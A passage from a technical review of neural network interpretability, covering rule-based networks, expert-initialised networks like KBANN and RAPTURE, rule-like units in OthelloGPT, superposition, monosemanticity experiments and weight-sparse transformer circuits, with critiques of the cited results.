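The chess result is the strongest evidence for strict rule sets. Nine rules predict as well as boosted trees, while the other rule network needs about 50 times as many rules. Perreault and colleagues note that an exact logical description of this problem exists, which may explain why the rules did so well. On the wine data, which has no known logical description, a decision diagram with four rules does slightly better than the Neural Logic Network with 29.

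The adult row is misleading, probably because it mixes two definitions of F1. XGBoost scores 70.5% here but 80.6% in Wang and colleagues' table. F1 for a class is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the share of all cases that the model correctly assigns to that class and e is the share of all cases it misclassifies. Wang and colleagues found that XGBoost was 86.1% accurate. At that accuracy, an F1 of 70.5% for high earners implies about 90.9% for everyone else, and the average of the two is 80.7%. So Perreault and colleagues seem to have scored XGBoost on high earners only. Their figure for the Rule-based Representation Learner is close to Wang and colleagues' own, so it is probably an average over both classes. That network would score about 70% on high earners alone. If the Neural Logic Network's 65.4% also refers to high earners, the real gap between the two networks is about five points rather than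 15.

Neither network is readable on this data set. The Neural Logic Network's 69 rules have about 23 conditions each, or some 1,560 in total, counting every value of a category separately. Wang and colleagues report an average of only 5.7 conditions per rule, but short rules help little if there are thousands of them. They suggest looking at the rules with large weights first. They also acknowledge that the many rules with small weights make the network more accurate and less interpretable, so someone who reads only the rules with large weights gets a less faithful picture of the network.

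One of their rules, from the bank data, has the highest weight among those they print. It favours customers who

- have a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1,
- are married,
- had fewer than five contacts in the current campaign,
- responded successfully to an earlier campaign, and
- had at least one earlier contact.

The last condition is redundant, since an earlier campaign can't succeed with a customer it never contacted. Wang and colleagues conclude from such rules that middle-aged married people with low balances are more likely to open a deposit, and that the bank could change its strategy in response. This conclusion goes too far because the rule only adds points to a total, and other rules may subtract them. Even if a rule predicted deposits perfectly, the bank couldn't use it to predict what would happen if these customers were treated differently.

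As well as counting conditions, Wei and Zhu measure how often a rule is right on the cases it covers, how few cases it covers, and how little it overlaps with other rules. RNS does well on all three measures, and its rules average fewer than eight conditions. But a rule that describes a single patient in full detail would also score almost perfectly. True rules can be broad and can overlap, as "x1 and x2" and "x3" do, so a network that finds them may even score worse. Wei and Zhu also tested whether RNS could recover known rules from artificial data. It reproduced four small rule sets exactly, but the test was very easy, with three inputs and 25,000 training examples.

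### Would another run give the same rules?

A bank or hospital that retrains its network presumably hopes to get roughly the same rules. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues report how often training from different random starts produced the same rules, and the main text of Wei and Zhu's paper doesn't either. All three groups trained repeatedly to average accuracy, so they could have compared the rules with little extra work.

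Two of these networks, the Rule-based Representation Learner and RNS, draw their possible thresholds at random before training and never adjust them. This makes exact agreement between runs practically impossible when inputs are continuous. The bank rule's limit of 2,606.1 is therefore partly due to chance, and another run might have produced 2,450 or 2,800. A fair test of stability would count such rules as the same if they covered nearly the same customers.

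Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that their random search can produce different rule sets that predict equally well, so different users may draw different conclusions from the same data. They don't report in the main text how often this happens, but their kidney data gives some indication. It covers 400 people, and cross-validation produced five networks with 34 rules in total. When they merged the five networks and deleted what they didn't need, 11 rules remained, and these classified all 400 people correctly.

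The drop from 34 to 11 rules doesn't measure agreement directly, because the procedure also removes rules that are different but unnecessary. The networks also differed in more than their random starts, since any two shared only three-quarters of their training data. Some of the 11 rules are still redundant. Rules with continuous inputs give outputs slightly below 1, and a second, overlapping rule brings the total a little closer to 1, so training favors keeping both.

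Four of the 11 are enough for a perfect score. They predict kidney disease if any of these holds:

1. Albumin is not zero, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3.
2. Red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3.
3. The patient has diabetes.
4. Red blood cells are abnormal, pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3.

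Rule 3 can't be true in general, because many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. It works here only because the sample apparently includes no such people. Rule 4 looks like an ad hoc fix for a few unusual patients. Perreault and colleagues warn against taking the perfect score as proof that the rules are exact, and suggest treating the rules as leads for experts to investigate.

They also merged five versions of the Rule-based Representation Learner on the same data. The merged model had 13 rules and again fit every patient, but most of its rules were single risk factors, such as high blood sugar, that added points for or against the disease. These two very different models are a small real-life example of the equally accurate rivals discussed earlier. Data from more patients would probably rule out one or both.

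Rules of this sort can fit the training data better than another method's rules but generalise somewhat worse to new kinds of data. Perreault and colleagues trained a Neural Logic Network to recognise attacks on a computer network and compared it with Logical Analysis of Data, a method that finds rules by mathematical optimisation. The Neural Logic Network's 24 rules had an F1 of 99.7% on the training data, against 95.9% for the other method's 37 rules. On test data with 16 additional types of attack, the Neural Logic Network scored 81.4% and Logical Analysis of Data scored 84.8%.

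### Starting from an expert's rules

Another approach is to start with rules instead of hoping that training finds them. An expert writes down what is known, a program turns each concept into a unit, and training corrects the details. Each unit starts with a name, but that name may no longer fit after training.

KBANN, the system behind Towell and Shavlik's work on extracting rules, is the best-known example. As Mahoney and Mooney describe it, the program gives each concept a unit and chooses weights that approximate the "and" and "or" of the expert's rules. It then adds weak links from every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so that training can bring in facts the expert left out, and trains the whole network by standard backpropagation. The added links help accuracy, but they can change what a unit represents. A unit that initially represented a particular stretch of DNA can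 end up responding to positions all along the string.

Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from trained KBANN networks. These rules usually agreed with the network, though not on most of the examples the network got wrong. They were a good approximation to the revised knowledge, but not an exact equivalent of the network. Perreault and colleagues write that KBANN's initial knowledge could not be extracted again after training, because the network had spread it over many units. This is too strong if it means that no rules could be extracted. Mahoney and Mooney more accurately object that dropping weak links leaves "no guarantee that the two representations are equivalent". Recovering the expert's original rules unchanged would be a strange goal anyway, since training was meant to correct them.

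RAPTURE, Mahoney and Mooney's own system, doesn't need to translate its weights back into rules because they remain the rules' certainty factors throughout training. It also protects the units' meanings better. It starts with no extra links between layers, connects any input it adds later directly to an output, and deletes any link whose weight changes sign during training. A unit for an intermediate concept can therefore lose some of its evidence, but it can't gain new kinds of evidence or reverse the effect of the evidence it already has.

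Some of the experts' rules changed meaning before training began. One rule for promoters required T at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7. Mahoney and Mooney split it into three rules, one for each base, with a certainty factor of 0.536 each. If all three bases match, the unit's value is 1 − 0.464³, or 0.90, as intended. But two matches now give 0.78, when they would have given 0 under the original rule, which required all three. The change suits promoters, which probably need only enough matching bases.

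Mahoney and Mooney tested the system on three sets of expert rules, always alongside a version that started with none:

| Problem | Examples | Effect of starting with expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 106 | Significantly more accurate; training only adjusted the rules' strengths and added none |
| Soybean diseases | 562 | Ahead with few training examples; no significant difference by 150 |
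| Infectious diseases (MYCIN's rules) | 115 | Significantly more accurate |

On soybeans, the version without expert rules was slightly more accurate at the end of training. The expert rules evidently reduced the amount of training data needed, but judging by final accuracy, there is no reason to prefer them to the rules that training found alone. On the infectious diseases, an ordinary network did significantly better than RAPTURE at two of the training-set sizes. Mahoney and Mooney suspect that it benefited from hidden units and facts that the expert rules didn't use. Keeping the units' meanings fixed may therefore have reduced accuracy there.

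These experiments can't show whether a unit still represents the concept it is named after, because the data have labels only for the final answer. The DNA data, for example, don't record whether the region around position −10 was intact in each string, so training never compared the output of the unit for that region with a correct value. The unit's inputs limit what it can represent, but training can still change its meaning within those limits.

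Biologists have applied the same idea to much larger networks. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes networks that predict a cell's state from the activity of its genes. Each unit represents a protein or gene, and each link represents a possible regulatory relationship from public databases. According to the paper, an ordinary network reveals little about biology because its hidden units have no biological counterpart and because it is "inherently instable", meaning that very different networks can predict about equally well.

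Naming the units solves the problem of missing counterparts but may not solve the instability. Suppose a receptor acts on two proteins, B and C, and either can switch on the same gene. One training run could send the whole signal through B and another through C, with identical predictions. Because the paper treats the weights as estimates of each protein's regulatory importance, biologists would reach different conclusions from the two runs about which protein matters. The training method is designed with interpretability in mind, but the evidence that matters here is agreement between repeated runs. Even that agreement could reflect the wiring diagram more than the cells, because a protein with many links in the database has more chances to look important.

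### Whether the rules help people

Readable rules are supposed to help people predict what a model will do or notice when it is wrong. The comparisons above mostly use rule length as a proxy for this. Wang and colleagues ran no studies with human subjects, and Qiao and colleagues measured only accuracy and the size of the rule sets. Mahoney and Mooney cite a 1981 finding that users generally reject a system's conclusions unless they are given a meaningful explanation. That finding is about whether people accept a model, and a convincing explanation can lead them to accept a bad one.

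In a fairly simple controlled test, one group of doctors would see the kidney model's four rules and another would see only its predictions. Both groups would then guess the model's answers for new patients and pick out the cases where it is likely to fail. The diabetes rule would be a good test case, because a doctor who reads it should see immediately that it will misdiagnose diabetics with healthy kidneys. If the doctors with the rules caught this mistake more often, that would show the rules are useful even though one of them is false.

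Perreault and colleagues report that some of the rules their network learned from the adult data use gender or country of origin to predict who has a high income. They warn that such rules could do harm if a lender adopted them as policy, and recommend publishing the rules so that the people affected can check them. A reader can object to these rules as discriminatory without knowing the true ones. But the list contains 1,560 conditions, so an auditor would do better to search it for "gender" than to read it all.

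## Do units in ordinary networks settle on rules unprompted?

Training rewards an ordinary network only for correct outputs, so nothing encourages a unit to settle on a rule. If units often did so anyway, special designs would hardly be necessary, and the main task would be to find the rules after training.

### Rule-like units in a network trained on Othello

Othello is a useful test because its rules are simple and exact. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs from the start. A move is legal if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Each possible line gives an "and" rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". The 60 squares that start empty have 960 such rules in total, each with three to eight literals.

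OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned from sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules in its hidden units. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's output from the state of the board and the latest move, using at most four yes/no questions. Each path that ends in a high output is an "and" rule, and together these rules form a rule set for the unit.

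In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in output for 913 of the 2,048 units, or 45%. Most of the rule-like units were in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes which moves are legal. The earlier layers seem to build a representation of the board spread across many units.

A unit can pass this test without having settled on a single rule, because the tree may contain several rules and leave up to 30% of the variation in the unit's output unexplained. The literals are also facts about the board that earlier layers have to compute from the list of moves. On the other hand, 428 of the 960 rules have more than four literals, so no path through these trees can state them in full. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss units with longer rules. Their 45% is the share of units that rules describe, so it doesn't measure how many of the rules have a unit.

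Changing the units gives better evidence that the trees describe something the network uses. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like units in whole layers with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those units, or fixing them at their average output, made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In a more detailed test, they chose, for each square, two lines that could each make a move there legal. They switched off the units whose trees respond to one of the lines, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

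| Fall in the move's probability | Positions where the targeted line makes it legal | Positions where the other line makes it legal |
|---|---|---|
| To less than 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| To less than 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The units matter more for the line their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the targeted positions. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, so the units they found are only part of how it applies the rule.

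### Looking for single concepts

A network trained on less orderly data may have fewer units of this kind. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched TabPFN, a general-purpose network for predictions from tables, for units that respond to only one concept. They used four tasks with emergency department records and treated diagnosis codes as the concepts.

For each diagnosis, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much their outputs reveal about it. A unit's score is −ln of the share of units that are at least as informative as it is, so the top unit scores −ln(1/2,304) ≈ 7.74. Its selectivity for a diagnosis is that score divided by the sum of its scores for all diagnoses. A unit that scores 6 for one diagnosis and a total of 2 for the others has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first.

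Most units had low scores and low selectivity. The best selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. With a score of 6.13, this unit ranked only fifth for that diagnosis. On two of the four tasks, even the best combination of unit and diagnosis was not statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found some moderately selective units but none that respond almost exclusively to one concept.

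But this is fairly weak evidence against rules. A unit that computed "low oxygen and high heart rate" exactly could have low selectivity because that combination occurs with many diagnoses. The scores also depend on ranks, so a unit can have the top score for a diagnosis and still carry little information about it.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) found much more specialisation in ordinary networks trained on artificial data. Each example had 60 inputs and belonged to one of 25 clusters. Of the inputs, 25 indicated the cluster, another 25 determined the answer, one for each cluster, and ten were irrelevant. A person could describe the task with 25 instructions such as "in cluster 3, use input 28". The networks had 4,096 hidden units and were given no separate cluster labels.

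The researchers called a unit specialised if at least 81% of its total squared weight was on the two inputs for one cluster. They called a specialised unit monosemantic, or single-meaning, if that cluster also accounted for more than half of its activity, measured by squared output with all clusters counted equally.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialised | Specialised and single-meaning (approximate) |
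|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 10% |
| GELU, a smoother version of ReLU | 431 | 78% | 36% |
| ReGLU, which multiplies a ReLU by a second weighted sum | 406 | 44% | 42% |
| SwiGLU, a smoother version of ReGLU | 249 | 58% | 41% |

Both percentages are shares of the active units. Randomly oriented weights produced practically no specialised units, so the ones in the table must have come from training. The two functions that multiply had the highest shares of single-meaning units, perhaps because one part of the unit can switch off the other outside its cluster, much as a failed literal switches off an "and" unit. But "more than half" is a lenient standard for a single meaning, and most active units still didn't meet it.

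### Why sharing units can pay

Superposition gives a network a reason to spread conditions over several units. Suppose a layer has four units, A to D, and must detect six conditions, "a1 and b1" to "a6 and b6". If each unit detected one condition, two conditions would be left over. However, four units form six different pairs, so every condition can have its own pair:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
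|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |

Each unit adds up the six inputs for its three conditions, subtracts 1 and turns a negative total into 0. The next layer marks a condition as true if the outputs of that condition's two units add up to more than 1.5.

| True inputs | A | B | C | D | Condition 1 (A + B) | Condition 2 (A + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
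| a1 and b1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, yes | 1, no |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, no | 1, no |
| a1 and a6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, no | 0, no |
| a1, b1 and a2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3, yes | 2, yes (wrong) |

The layer computes all six conditions correctly as long as no more than two inputs are true at once. With three true inputs, its output can be wrong, as in the last row. Superposition is therefore useful when there are many conditions and few of them matter at once. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* cites an earlier proof that n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n two-input conditions this way, which is far more than n in a large layer.

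The drawback is that no unit has its own rule. Unit A turns on when condition 1, 2 or 3 holds, but also when a1 and a2 are true and none of the conditions holds. Someone who examined only unit A would find neither a target rule nor a reliable combination of target rules.

### Codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability* also tests whether gradient descent finds such codes. In one experiment, the target was eight rules with two literals each, and each of the 16 inputs appeared in exactly one rule. The hidden layer had 16 ReLU units, twice the number needed for one unit per rule.

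Training spread the rules over several units anyway. Both inputs of the rule "x3 and x11" had positive weights on the same six units, which formed the code for that rule. One of the six, unit 4, also belonged to the codes for three other rules. It responded about as strongly to x3 and x4, which belong to different rules, as to x3 and x11. The network could still distinguish the two pairs because x3 and x4 shared only two coding units. Another unit, with a negative output weight, also lowered the output for x3 and x4 but barely lowered it for x3 and x11.

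A shortage of units can't explain this. The paper hypothesizes that far more solutions share units between rules than don't, so gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with shared units. A rough count makes this plausible. There are about 5 × 10⁸ ways to give each of eight rules its own unit out of 16, and about 10²⁹ ways to give each rule a code of five units, though many of those codes would overlap too much to work.

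The target rules can still be recovered from the weights. Inputs from the same rule have weights of similar size throughout the hidden layer, though sometimes with opposite signs. One can therefore match each input with the one whose absolute weights correlate most closely with its own. Across a range of network sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting, this method recovered almost all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to predict well. It doesn't require running the network, but this version assumes that every rule has exactly two literals.

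The target can be recovered from the network as a whole, even though hardly any single unit corresponds to a rule. Anyone who inspected the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the target.

In the earlier experiments with four-literal rules, the networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, and errors began to appear when there were about as many rules as hidden units. The paper explains this by counting positive weights. About half of the hidden units have positive output weights, and about half of those units' input weights are positive. With 32 hidden units, this gives 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. A unit needs four of these to code a rule, so there is room for about 64 coding units, counting a unit once for every rule it codes. With 32 rules, that is two per rule. Errors began when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2.

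A network with one unit per rule could also have held 32 rules, so sharing units gave these networks no extra capacity. According to the paper, they don't really achieve superposition. Superposition therefore explains why sharing units can be worthwhile, but apparently not why these networks shared them.

### One trained network, many explanations

Different rule sets can fit the same data, and different explanations can fit the same trained weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. They tried every way of deleting units and connections, and found 85 smaller networks within it that still computed exclusive-or perfectly.

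Next, they looked for ways to label each remaining unit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is an "or" unit, and with a cut-off of 1.5, it is an "and" unit. The labels also have to make sense together, which rules out some combinations, but the average smaller network still had about 536 complete labellings. Units that output only 0 or 1 would avoid this ambiguity, because any cut-off between the two gives the same gate, but a network of such units could still contain several smaller networks that do the whole task.

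Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for exclusive-or. They searched the network for groups of units that behave like each formula's intermediate steps, even when the units' values are changed. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

The median number of labellings that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, probably because it left fewer parts of the network unused.

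Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may be acceptable if they all help people predict or control the network. It is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which rule a unit has learned. But the count of 85 is partly due to a lenient test, which a smaller network may pass by doing the task alone, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They don't expect preferring simpler explanations to be enough, since that failed to single out one explanation in their experiments.

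A larger network may contain only one version of some information. In OthelloGPT, Singh and colleagues trained a simple readout to tell from a layer's activity whether a square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and it was right 99.4% of the time. After they removed the two directions the readout used, a newly trained one was right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing. The network seems to have just one such representation of the board at that layer, but each direction combines many of the layer's values, so it needn't correspond to a single unit.

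### Units or groups of units

These results could mean that ordinary units partly settle on rules by themselves. The Othello and cluster experiments support this, since nothing in the training required so many units to match game rules or clusters. Some of the remaining units may also follow rules that the researchers' tests were too narrow to find.

The other reading is that the rules involve several units together, so looking at single units misses them. The shared codes support this, and *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds some practical support. It selects the hidden units that best separate one class from the others, gives each unit a threshold and builds rules from the results. Individual units sometimes exceed their thresholds for the wrong class, but the rule sets built from them agreed with the original networks on 90% to 93% of cases across four small benchmarks.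 The rules use conditions such as "unit 17 is above its threshold", so the method needs another step to explain each condition in terms of the inputs.

The networks trained on Boolean formulas are the best evidence for the second reading, because they had short target rules and enough units for all of them. They clearly fail for Fu's purposes, because their units don't settle on one rule each. But the outcome can depend on ordinary details of training, and these results don't mean that units always share rules.

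### Steering units towards one meaning

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, provided early evidence that units in ordinary networks can settle on rules unprompted. In their main task, a network with 1,024 hidden units received 64 numbers that mixed together 512 features, and had to work out the features' original values. Each feature was present in one example out of 64. They counted a unit as single-meaning if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its response when they tested the features separately.

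Changing only the learning rate, or step size, strongly affected how many units had a single meaning. With the highest rate in one comparison, 503 features had exactly one single-meaning unit and five had two. With low rates, most units mixed features. The networks had reached different minima with the same loss (the error that training minimises).

Jermyn and colleagues also found that single-meaning units had negative biases, so they tried starting every bias at about −1. This filters out weak signals from unrelated features, but at first it keeps every unit off, so none can learn. They gradually moved the biases towards zero until units began to respond, and stopped this adjustment halfway through training. This produced mostly single-meaning units, even at low learning rates.

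The effect on the loss depended on the number of units:

| Hidden units | Loss compared with a normal start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

The main drawback is that giving each of the 512 features its own unit takes somewhat more than 512 units, and a wider layer needs more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the extra computation by leaving out random connections, but even modest cuts raised the loss considerably. Sparse transformers are a later attempt to make networks readable by removing connections. With the negative start, about 65 mixed units also remained in the 1,024-unit networks, regardless of how they were trained.

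These units settled on single features, not on "and" rules. On a second task, which required the absolute difference between two sets of features, the negative start wasn't reliable without a higher learning rate or a slower change in the biases, so the method might need further adjustment for rules with several literals.

Penalties can also encourage units to specialise, but they can have the opposite effect. Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tested this on networks with a single input and as many hidden units as training examples. Each unit responds most strongly at one input value, its centre, and less strongly further away. They tried three penalties, separately and together:

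- The coverage penalty is large if a training example has no centre nearby.
- The separation penalty is large if centres are close together.
- The overlap penalty is large if several units respond to the same example.

The specialisation score is the number of units whose centres are nearest to at least one example, divided by the number of examples. A score of 1 means every example has its own unit.

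| Penalties | Score with 30 examples | Score with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Coverage only | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The overlap penalty caused the collapse. It is meant to make units respond to different examples, but a unit that responds to none also satisfies it. With 100 examples, this penalty pushed every centre outside the range of the data. The coverage penalty doesn't reward this, because it grows or stays the same as a centre moves further out.

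Adding the overlap penalty changed the average error on the training examples by less than 10%. Alba and López-Rubio take this as evidence that the networks still fitted the data equally well and only their units had gone wrong. But the correct answers were random numbers between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give an average squared error of about 0.083. With ten or more examples, the networks' average errors were between 0.084 and 0.093, with or without the overlap penalty. The networks had hardly learned the data, so these experiments can't show how much accuracy a network that had learned its data would lose by specialising.

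## Larger networks built to be readable

A unit that settles on one rule is only one way to make a network readable. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort networks with built-in explanations into five families:

| Family | What a person reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much each input adds to the answer | "Albumin adds 0.8 to the score" |
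| Function | A curve or formula | "Energy is half of mass times speed squared" |
| Concept | Scores for named concepts | "Striped wings: yes" |
| Prototype | Similarity to stored examples | "Looks like training case 212" |
| Rule | Explicit conditions | "x1 and not x2" |

The units of Wang and colleagues and of Qiao and colleagues belong to the rule family, as do networks of ordinary units trained to use few connections. To extract rules from the ordinary units, researchers round each unit's inputs and output to 0 or 1, list the combinations that occur in the data, and turn this truth table into a rule. A full table has only eight rows for a unit with three inputs but about 10¹⁵ for a unit with 50, and almost none of those 10¹⁵ combinations occur in the data.

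Other families are more flexible but have different weaknesses. An additive network, from the attribution family, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so the contributions it displays are exact. However, it can't compute exclusive-or with any choice of curves and cut-off. Its scores for 0, 0 and 1, 1 always add up to the same total as its scores for 0, 1 and 1, 0, but exclusive-or requires only the last two to score above the cut-off. Adding a function for every pair of inputs solves this, but 20 inputs need 190 functions for their pairs. A prototype network measures similarity in a hidden layer, so a person may not see what two similar examples have in common.

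### Transformers with very few connections

The largest networks here with evidence of readable parts are transformers that don't use explicit rules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections has little opportunity to mix conditions, but it could still have more than one meaning.

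They mainly wanted to read circuits, small groups of units and connections that carry out a task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they froze as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

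One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit contains a detector that activates for either kind of mark, and a classifier that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's parts keep the same meaning across all the training data.

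Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. The table gives a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the detector outputs 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Length | Average | Closing brackets |
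|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then confirmed them in the trained model, which is good evidence that reading a circuit can be useful. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. However, the circuit computes an average that usually agrees with the rule that determines the right answer, not the rule itself.

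Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, in training and in use. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as unsolved. Adding units while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the models more capable and more readable, so the limit may not be fundamental.

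### Reading single weights, and doubts about the circuits

A small circuit explains a network's behaviour on one task, but the circuit's weights may do other things on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a small program to recognise those places. Then they restored the weight only in the places the program identified and, in a separate test, only in the remaining places.

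Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only in the places the program predicts leaves the loss 0.002 too high, those places account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves the loss 0.009 too high, they account for 10%. This description passes, because the test requires at least 75% in the predicted places and at most 25% elsewhere. A description that always applies would explain nothing, so the program also may not select more than half of the text.

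| Model | Non-zero weights that pass on one new sample | Non-zero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse transformer trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary transformer trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary transformer | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and the difference holds among weights with effects of similar size. Even so, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

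The circuits may also be artifacts of the deletion procedure used to find them. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on three language tasks, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then tested a nonsense task, in which a sentence with a male name should continue with "is" and one with a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right, while the circuit for a sensible pronoun task had about ten nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the procedure probably assembled this circuit from parts that do something else in the full network.

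Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The examples used to find the circuit always contained one male and one female name, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences because they followed the other rule.

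The replication deleted units by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a task as simple as matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results are stronger evidence against the deletion procedure than against sparse training, but the small circuits were the main evidence that sparse training works.

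### Few active units, and mixtures of experts

Another approach is to limit how many units are on at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on simple children's stories. The model had five layers of 8,192 hidden units, and only the eight with the largest outputs in each layer stayed on for each word. During training, they replaced units that almost never came on, a step much like the resets of Perreault and colleagues.

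In the readability test, a language model described each of 100 units from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the unit would be on in new examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. Width explains only a little of the difference, because an ordinary model with as many units as the sparse one scored 66.7%.

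Small groups of units could also reproduce individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven units alone preserved 95% of this probability, but removing them still left 20% of it, so other units also contribute. For 14 of 15 other examples, 50 or fewer units were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

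The drawback is that the sparse model has eight times as many hidden units as the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues hope this width will be practical because mixtures of experts already make networks much wider without a matching increase in computation. A mixture of experts contains many subnetworks, and a routing component selects a few of them for each word. However, the router saves computation by skipping the experts it doesn't select, while the sparse layer has to calculate all 8,192 totals to find the eight largest.

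Mixtures of experts don't solve the problem of mixed meanings by themselves. Even if the router sends each expert a single topic, the expert's units can mix conditions within that topic. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that units in such models remain mixed. Shrinking every expert to a single unit would give something close to their own sparse layer. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights, partly because a network that uses only some of its weights at a time may be less likely to share units between tasks.

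### Logic gates and products

Logic gate networks provide a stronger guarantee, since every unit ends up as an exact gate, but they lose considerable accuracy, as Gerlach's results on photographs showed. A gate may also be easy to read without being informative. For example, "Pixel 37 is bright and pixel 502 isn't" is a clear condition, but it does little to explain why a picture shows a horse.

A network that processes a sequence can use the same gate at every step. For example, a single exclusive-or gate that combines each new input with its own previous output computes the parity of a sequence of any length, while a rule set for 20 inputs needs 524,288 rules.

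Gradient descent may still not find it, because the error is nearly flat around an even mixture of gates, much as in the tree tensor network described earlier. Trying all 16 gates would be much easier here.

A different advantage of bilinear layers is that researchers can analyse them exactly from their weights, without running any examples. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no other activation function. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and a single matrix lists how much each pair contributes to that output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that researchers use such matrices to find circuits rather than to explain single weights.

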